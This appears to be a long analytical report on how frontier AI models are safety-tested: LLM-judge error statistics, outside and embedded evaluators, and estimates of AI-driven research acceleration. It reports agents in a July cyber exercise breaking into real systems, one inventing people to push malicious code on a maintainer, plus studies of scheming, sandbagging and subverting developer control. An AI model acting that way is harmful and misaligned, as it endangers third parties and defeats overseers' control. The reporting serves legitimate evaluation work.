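The judge flags 6.5% of conversations as failures, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and three-quarters of those flags are wrong. Yet its verdict is correct in 94.7% of conversations, almost the same as Hy3's rate of agreement with people in DiagSafe. Overall agreement is a poor guide when failures are rare, because a judge that passed every conversation would be right 98% of the time without catching a single failure.

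If an evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, she can work backwards. The observed rate consists of the failures that the judge catches plus its false alarms:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

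The correction needs good estimates of both error rates, and for rare failures the specificity matters most. An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the corrected failure rate by about 1.3 points, which is a lot when the true rate is 2%. She needs about 1,800 safe outputs with human labels to estimate a specificity of 95% to within one point, at 95% confidence. DiagSafe's human check covered 236 outputs, counting both safe and unsafe ones.

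### Why the correction can fail

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new outputs as on the outputs that people checked. The next table shows three models that each have a true failure rate of 2%. The judge's sensitivity is 80% for all three, but its specificity varies because the models write differently. The evaluator measured a specificity of 95% on the middle model and uses that figure for all three.

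| Actual specificity | Judge reports | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.5% | −0.6% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 8.5% |

She would conclude that one model is more than four times as dangerous as another, although they are equally safe. She could tell from the negative rate that something is wrong, but 8.5% looks plausible.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that such shifts happen. The researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. On a balanced set, the denominator of the formula equals twice the accuracy minus one. At 58% accuracy it is only 0.16, so any error in the observed rate becomes about six times larger. At 45% it is negative, which makes the formula unusable.

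Attacks can also exploit a judge's mistakes unintentionally. Best-of-N tries many slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose the tested model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. After 50 independent attempts, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, which the evaluator would record as a successful attack. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms.

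They made that adjustment by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. By their counts, precision was only about 22%, as people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful (the paper seems to swap the two percentages). Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add the failures the judge missed. In the 10,000 conversations above, it would give 1.6% instead of 2%.

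The paper's findings do not contradict DiagSafe's 95.3%, because its judges were mostly older and had no rubric for each prompt, and its attacks sometimes produced garbled text. DiagSafe's attacks are readable instructions with a harmful request inside. Neither study tests a current frontier judge, with a rubric for each prompt, on the kind of attacks that defeated the older judges. Until someone does, an evaluator should have people check a sample from every combination of model and attack being compared.

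### Who gains from automated grading?

Small groups gain a lot from these rubrics. In DiagSafe, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B agreed with people slightly more often when it had rubrics than Hy3 did with a generic prompt. A university group could run a model of that size on its own hardware. Li and colleagues also plan to release their rubrics, which would save others the work of producing them, but a developer could then train its models on those rubrics.

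*ADVERSA* shows that one person can test frontier models without outside funding, but that a small budget limits the findings. Owiredu-Ashley tested three models and had three judges grade every answer, all in 65 minutes. He had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, so he ran 15. These were enough to show that his system worked, but too few to tell which model was safer.

A group that uses a closed model as its judge also depends on that model's developer. The developer may update the judge during a study, and the judge may refuse to read harmful material, as commercial models did when Hugging Face's investigators needed help with attack logs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that submitting harmful queries for judgment frequently led to account suspensions, so researchers can lose their accounts for grading answers as well as for attacking a model. An open-weight judge avoids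 these problems, and Kimi K2.6's scores on RuVerBench suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small.

Checking the judge model's grades is harder to automate. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to produce 2,458 labels, or 12 minutes per label. At that pace, the 1,800 labels needed for a good estimate of specificity would take about 370 hours, though short conversations take less time to label. A subject such as virology would also require specialist labellers, and few small groups can afford them. A small group can now produce thousands of graded results but may be unable to show that the grades are right.

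### When is the method good enough?

Model-written rubrics are adequate for finding examples of failure if a person reads each example before anyone reports it. A false alarm then wastes a few minutes, and a missed case matters less because the evaluator is not claiming to have found everything. The rubrics are also reasonable for measuring large differences. On DiagSafe, all 11 models in the main test gave unsafe answers 1.9 to 8.4 times as often when the harmful request was inside an ordinary-looking task as they did on the benchmark's other prompts. Errors by the judge could change those ratios, but probably don't explain an effect that large and consistent.

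Models grade more reliably when the rubric asks simple questions. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), an older open-weight model graded school science answers. It was right 76% of the time when it chose between two grades but only 57% with five. The researchers also ran the model ten times on each answer and left the uncertain cases to people. With two grades, this raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% on the answers the model still graded, while the share it graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. An evaluator could use disagreement between runs in the same way, but would still need to check some verdicts on which the runs agree, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

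The safest way to estimate a failure rate is to have the judge sort the conversations and have people decide which ones are failures. In the example with 10,000 conversations, people would read all 650 that the judge flagged and a random 1,000 of the 9,350 that it passed. They would confirm 160 failures among the flagged conversations and expect to find about four in the random sample, which implies about 37 among all 9,350. The estimate is again close to 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.6%. At three minutes per conversation, the reading takes about 83 hours, compared with 500 hours to read all 10,000. This approach assumes that people recognise a failure when they see one, but not that the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next.

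The retailer's claim of fewer than one leak in 1,000 conversations is harder to support. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% misses one leak in five, so the evaluator needs about 3,750 conversations without a confirmed leak instead of 3,000. At a specificity of 95%, the judge would raise about 190 false alarms even if the agent never leaked, and a person could read those in nine or ten hours. But the 80% sensitivity has to hold for the kinds of leak this agent produces. If the agent usually leaks by confirming a guess, and neither the rubric nor the judge counts that as a leak, the sensitivity is close to zero and running more conversations will not help.

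## Who runs these evaluations today?

By June 2026, four of the nine leading AI developers had named a total of 13 outside organisations that helped test their flagship models, and the other five had named none. These counts come from tables in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade the companies on their published documents and survey answers. A handful of the 13 organisations work for several developers at once, so an accident at one of them, or a developer's refusal to give one access, can affect much of what outsiders learn about frontier models.

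### What each kind of evaluator does best

A developer's own staff can use material that no outsider has. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built tests from users' difficult conversations with its models, and used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate how Astra would behave at work. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, helps train and test new models. A model trained this way might learn to resist only familiar attacks, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that was not used in the training. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists expertise and low cost as the advantages of leaving such work to the companies, and conflict of interest as the main drawback.

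The best-known non-profits each specialise in one kind of hazard. METR studies how much a model can do by itself, Apollo Research studies deception, and SecureBio studies biological misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what a specialist can add. OpenAI supplied several variants of the model, including one with its external biological filters switched off and one that also lacked the model's own biological safeguards. With only the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although previous models had usually refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request on the test.

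Customers could not have found the fault, because the variants with full safeguards refused throughout, but they would have been relying on the filters alone. SecureBio had 15 working days between receiving the model and delivering its final report, and only five of them came after OpenAI sent the updated versions. That is short of the 20 days in Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that their longest period of outside access before release was between two and three weeks.

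Two other non-profits do related work but are not among the 13. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of a model that may be working against its developer, and Transluce builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave.

Commercial firms mostly specialize in one subject. Irregular measures how well models can hack, and Gray Swan tests whether text planted in a web page or document can hijack an agent. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Developers would find such a change much harder to measure if they hired a different firm for each model.

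Government institutes can spend months building a single test. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into, but GPT-6.2 Astra did. A typical successful run cost $168 in tokens, according to Engadget, so nearly all of the cost was in building the test. UK AISI also studies misalignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and could sabotage safety research. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the biological and hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

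None of the 13 organisations is a university, but academics do contribute as individual experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which a model must predict the outcomes of biology experiments. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public, so the model could not have seen the answers in its training data.

Bounties and contests bring in attackers whom developers might not have thought to hire. Anthropic's private programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI ran a two-month contest on GPT-5.5 that offered $25,000 to the first person to get past its safeguards on five biology questions with a single universal jailbreak. Participants in both must sign confidentiality agreements. Google's programme is open to almost anyone, pays up to $20,000 and lets finders choose when to publish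 if they give advance notice. Meta's pays up to $30,000 but covers only privacy and security flaws, and xAI's excludes model behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### Whom the developers name

The table is current as of 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Several of these companies have since released newer models.

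| Developer and model | Outside evaluators named | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | Deception, scheming, deliberate underperformance |
| | SecureBio | Biology |
| | Irregular, UK AISI | Cybersecurity |
| | CAISI | Biology, cybersecurity |
| | METR (not on GPT-5.5 itself) | AI research ability, loss of control |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity, misaligned behaviour |
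| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Between them: weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI | Refusal of harmful requests |
| | Handshake AI | Jailbreaks |
| | Apollo Research | Evaluation awareness, deception, loss of control |
| | Irregular | Cybersecurity |
| | SecureBio, Faculty AI, Deloitte, Frontier Design | Biosecurity |
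| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; the company says it commissioned no such tests | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | – |

The 13 names appear 18 times. Apollo Research appears three times, UK AISI, Irregular and SecureBio appear twice each, and the other nine appear once each. The four organisations that appear more than once account for half of the appearances.

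Evaluation is more concentrated for some hazards than for others. Apollo tested OpenAI's and Meta's models for deception, and it was one of only three evaluators for Google. Meta used four organisations for biosecurity, so none of them was indispensable.

These lists may leave out some testing. OpenAI told the institute that government testers sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, and it also used individual red-teamers whom the table does not count. Still, a developer that had paid for independent testing would have little reason to hide it, so the five blank entries probably mean little or no such testing took place, at least before release.

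OpenAI's evaluators have changed little since June. Four of its six also worked on GPT-6 Astra: UK AISI and Apollo, whose tests are covered in OpenAI's system card, and SecureBio and Irregular, which published their own assessments. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes the outside results as mixed. For example, Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI saw it carry out the simulated supply-chain attacks. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added Sequitur Research, which tested how much laboratory work the model could do by itself in a simulation. Anthropic is less specific in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which cites "external testing" as support for its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research.

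A longer list of outside evaluators doesn't necessarily mean better testing. Meta named eight and got a D+ for risk assessment in the *AI Safety Index*, while Anthropic named one and got a C+, the same grade as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI got a D−, and the other four companies failed. Meta's grade suggests that the experts gave little weight to the number of evaluators, but the grades also cover internal tests, uplift trials and bounties, so they don't measure the value of outside evaluators alone.

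As of June, none of the nine companies had reported hiring an independent expert to check whether its dangerous-capability tests were sound and whether it had interpreted the results correctly. METR has since done some of this work by reviewing sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

### When a shared evaluator has an accident

In July 2026, two outside evaluators discovered within a day of each other that models they were testing had acted against real targets. UK AISI began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a cyber exercise on 25 July. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The agents' instructions covered which systems were in scope but not how they could use the open internet, and UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

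The worst outcomes did not happen, partly because of luck. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

The exercise also let one developer's model affect another's when Sol used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view. A developer that tests only its own model does not face this risk, but an evaluator with several clients has to isolate their models from each other as well as from the internet.

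On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about its own incident, in which a model that was supposed to be offline broke into a real website. The same test environment had produced related incidents with models from other developers, which OpenAI does not name, so a single mistake by one contractor affected several companies' tests. Meta was also an Irregular client, but that alone doesn't establish that its models were involved.

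Both evaluators stopped the tests concerned. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed to the UK AISI incident. It paused some other external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. OpenAI did not announce a similar halt to outside testing at the time, but it promised to review how it agrees the scope of such tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test should stop. Irregular began writing containment guidance for the rest of the industry.

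The pause was reasonable, since running the same tests in a poorly contained environment would have put more strangers at risk, but it left less outside evidence about whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. In the company's own later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Ticong notes that Anthropic warned against treating these figures as predictions of real behaviour, and that in September it had still not finished reviewing UK AISI's transcripts.

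Having developers do all the testing themselves would not prevent such accidents, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Australian officials have also disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A shared evaluator adds the risk that one faulty set-up will affect several developers' models, and that fixing it will interrupt all of their tests.

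### Why the UK did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It also said it was working with the US government to give more US and foreign partners access as soon as possible, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek news site enikos.gr.

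This does not explain very much. The previous model, Mythos 5, was also restricted to selected US organisations, and UK AISI still tested it.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before the US shared the models with its partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) lists the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

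Mint takes the decision on Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying with the request. That is plausible, but Anthropic declined to comment on *Politico*'s report, and the July incident may also have made it more cautious about outside tests. A senior US official said reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both statements could be true if the American testers went first and finished early enough for UK AISI to test the model before release.

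UK AISI could presumably still test Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model. But Fable blocks some of the cybersecurity and biology work that the testers would want to measure. The testers also missed the period when a developer can most easily change its safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with unreleased configurations and internal security information. It said their findings had led it to improve its defences.

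The White House request did not end British access to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and UK AISI had published its test results by 2 December, when Digital Journal ran a report by the news agency AFP, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

UK AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard, and had tested Anthropic's models for years, but it still had no right to a copy of Mythos 5.1. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to get access to an unreleased model, and a foreign evaluator may now also need approval from the developer's government.

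### Countries and languages without early access

The UK and the US are the only countries whose institutes appear as pre-release testers in the *AI Safety Index*. The other eight members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science do not appear, though some may have tested models privately. A government that relies on published results therefore depends mainly on tests that reflect two other governments' priorities, even when the models affect its own systems. Australia's health data portal is an example, since no Australian body appears among the testers.

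Neither Mistral nor the three Chinese developers in the Index named an outside evaluator. Mistral, which the institute calls Europe's top AI company, came last overall. Beijing has an institute for AI safety and governance, and its founding dean, Yi Zeng, was one of the seven experts who graded the companies, but none of the Chinese developers named it as a tester. However, all three have released open-weight models, so outsiders can test at least those versions without permission.

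The Index's entries on pre-release testing describe the hazards, access and payments, but not which languages the evaluators covered. This is a serious omission because translated requests once got past GPT-4's refusals, a failure that even a skilled tester would have missed by working only in English. Local institutes would be well placed to look for such failures, since they can find native speakers who also know which insults, scams or rumours are dangerous in their own country. But most of these institutes would have to wait until a closed model was released and test it through an ordinary account.

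### Would more evaluators be better?

The strongest reason to keep the group of evaluators small is security. Every organisation that holds a version of a model without safeguards gives thieves another target, and the theft of METR's credits showed that even a careful evaluator can be robbed. Each new evaluator also has to learn how to contain capable agents, which proved difficult even for UK AISI and Irregular. A developer could reasonably prefer to work with two or three organisations that have already learned from their mistakes rather than twenty inexperienced ones.

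Skilled evaluators are also scarce. Few groups could spend five months building one simulated network, and even METR struggles to recruit. Having a small number of evaluators also makes models easier to compare, because each evaluator can run the same tests on many of them. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each hired a different firm to test for deception, a reader could not tell whether differences in the results came from the models or the tests.

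Sensitive hazards may also call for evaluation by public bodies. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that governments, or auditors they appoint, tend to be more involved when the risks are high and the information is sensitive. They can use classified material and don't depend on developers for income. But the study also warns that too much government involvement can make a regime less efficient. Thurnherr and colleagues add that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, because the tests can measure harmless skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory method.

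The main argument against concentration is that evaluators can share blind spots. Suppose a model has a flaw and each of two evaluators has a 60% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If they use the same tests in the same way, the chance stays near 60%. An evaluator with several clients can also repeat its mistake for each of them. If Apollo's tests couldn't detect some form of deception, Apollo could miss it in models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and three clean results would look like independent confirmation.

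Comparability and independence partly conflict, because using the same tests on every model makes the models easier to compare but catches fewer flaws than using different tests. For hazards as serious as biological weapons or autonomous hacking, it seems worth funding both a common test suite and at least one evaluator who designs their own tests. Meta came close to this for biosecurity by engaging four organisations, although their work included planning and interpretation as well as testing.

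Developers could also widen the range of tests without giving many more people access to dangerous models. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that one organisation can write a test and another can run it, and that some tests work on any model. A university virologist could write a set of questions and check them on public models, and UK AISI could then run them on an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The virologist would not need secure hardware or a contract with the developer. This approach works much better for fixed questions than for red teaming, where each attack depends on the model's last answer.

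## What do evaluators inside the companies see, and what may they publish?

Some questions about AI risk concern the company more than the model. An outsider with a copy of a model can't tell how often the developer's own AI agents break rules inside the company, or how much AI speeds up its researchers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that embedded evaluators would study such questions. Both companies kept some control over what the evaluators may publish, and Anthropic has already removed much of the evidence from one major report.

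### The two programmes

Anthropic's programme, announced on 15 October, has three tiers of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact parts of their reports. Those in the highest tier have access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the middle tier. Six METR employees are in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

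The METR staff have company laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. Krell gives no evidence about METR's workload, but he is probably right that METR will have to leave a lot unread.

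OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI also cites its commitments under September's White House accord. Each assessor has its own terms, many of which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

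| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six from METR (highest tier); SecureBio (lowest tier) | Six from Apollo; staff from Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Duration | CNA gives no end date for METR | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with a second stage of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Systems | METR: roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring data, depending on the assessor; no internal Slack |
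| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo and Transluce can talk to researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Scope | METR: Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | One or two defined subjects for each assessor |
| Payment | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens | METR takes no payment; OpenAI provides tools and computing power to Apollo and Transluce |
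| Redaction | METR: narrow categories only, and it may dispute redactions in public | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Approval to publish | SecureBio needs it; METR does not | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to use what staff tell it; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any subversion would be visible in their reasoning. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its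 scope. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". An employee who works on safety can normally ask colleagues for explanations, read their messages, and follow up anything odd. OpenAI's outside evaluators can do much less of this.

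Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees. Those two are presumably Apollo and Transluce, because their terms include contact with researchers.

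Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. A list of approved contacts makes this less likely, because OpenAI has to guess in advance who knows something useful and may be tempted to leave out its critics. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. That would probably discourage an employee from reporting a problem with her own managers.

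Apollo's publication terms also restrict its use of what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless it finds independent evidence, such as a log, or OpenAI formally attests that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what she said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing statement out of the report whenever Apollo can't find other evidence.

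The four assessments are also narrow in scope. thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it agreed to something "less expansive". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR had also said evaluators should ideally be able to use a developer's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying similar questions would. METR can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected.

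OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors are getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

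Ahmad may be right, but deep access to selected material is not what Altman promised. Anthropic also had no standards to follow when it gave METR broader access a month earlier, so the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic does withhold particular kinds of information from METR, but OpenAI decides in advance which subjects and people its assessors may examine.

A narrow assessment can still be useful. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for evidence to refute, unlike a general promise to look for problems. In four months, for example, evaluators could find an attempt at subversion during internal use, but confirming that there were none would be much harder.

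### Three dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers have since said they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its promise to embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

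These accounts don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the three people concerns what they did, while their criticism concerns how the company treats evaluators. They could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the programme, so their criticism is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed them unfairly.

The dismissals may still affect the new assessments. An employee who doesn't know exactly what her former colleagues shared can't tell whether she is close to making the same mistake, so she has a reason to say less to Apollo even when OpenAI has approved the conversation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA. Private interviews would make it easier to speak openly, but an employee would also need written guidance on what she may discuss.

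### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The Hugging Face investigation shows that the length of a visit matters. After OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the agents' behaviour. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

Three investigators working eight-hour days for six days would have 144 hours between them. Hugging Face's own staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse. If the investigators had read only those records, they would have had about 30 seconds for each action. OpenAI probably held much more material, such as the agents' reasoning.

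The investigators therefore "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

A person can often catch a false claim by opening the record that the agent cites. Missing details are harder to catch, because nobody knows which record to open. People can look for them by reading a random sample of the records in which the agent found nothing. If 300 such records contain nothing important, the investigators can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the others contain anything important. But 1% of 17,000 records is 170, and one of those might hold the explanation they need.

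The investigation is therefore much better evidence that the behaviour it documented occurred than that nothing worse happened. More time would help, but Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good methods for understanding what AI agents are doing, and why, when many work together.

### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

At Anthropic, METR studied a different question, how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four on site at OpenAI. The project began before the embedded programme, and Anthropic treats the two as separate.

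For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. The concern is that extreme and dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI development.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and efficiency, staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and documents on what AI had contributed to research by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share. Two of Anthropic's leading experts on the question met METR frequently, collected data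 and commented on the analysis. Their help probably let METR understand the data better, but it also gave the company a chance to influence the interpretation.

METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most METR staff on the project hold this view, though the team had disagreements and remains very uncertain.

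The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration could be measurement error.

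The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

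METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without that contribution would be roughly 1.2 times as fast.

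In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees gave much higher numbers, with users of the most capable internal model saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes staff 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The company could therefore be moving only about twice as fast even if every poll answer were accurate.

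METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. METR acknowledges that AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Both would make the estimate too high, but it could also be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further.

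### What Anthropic removed

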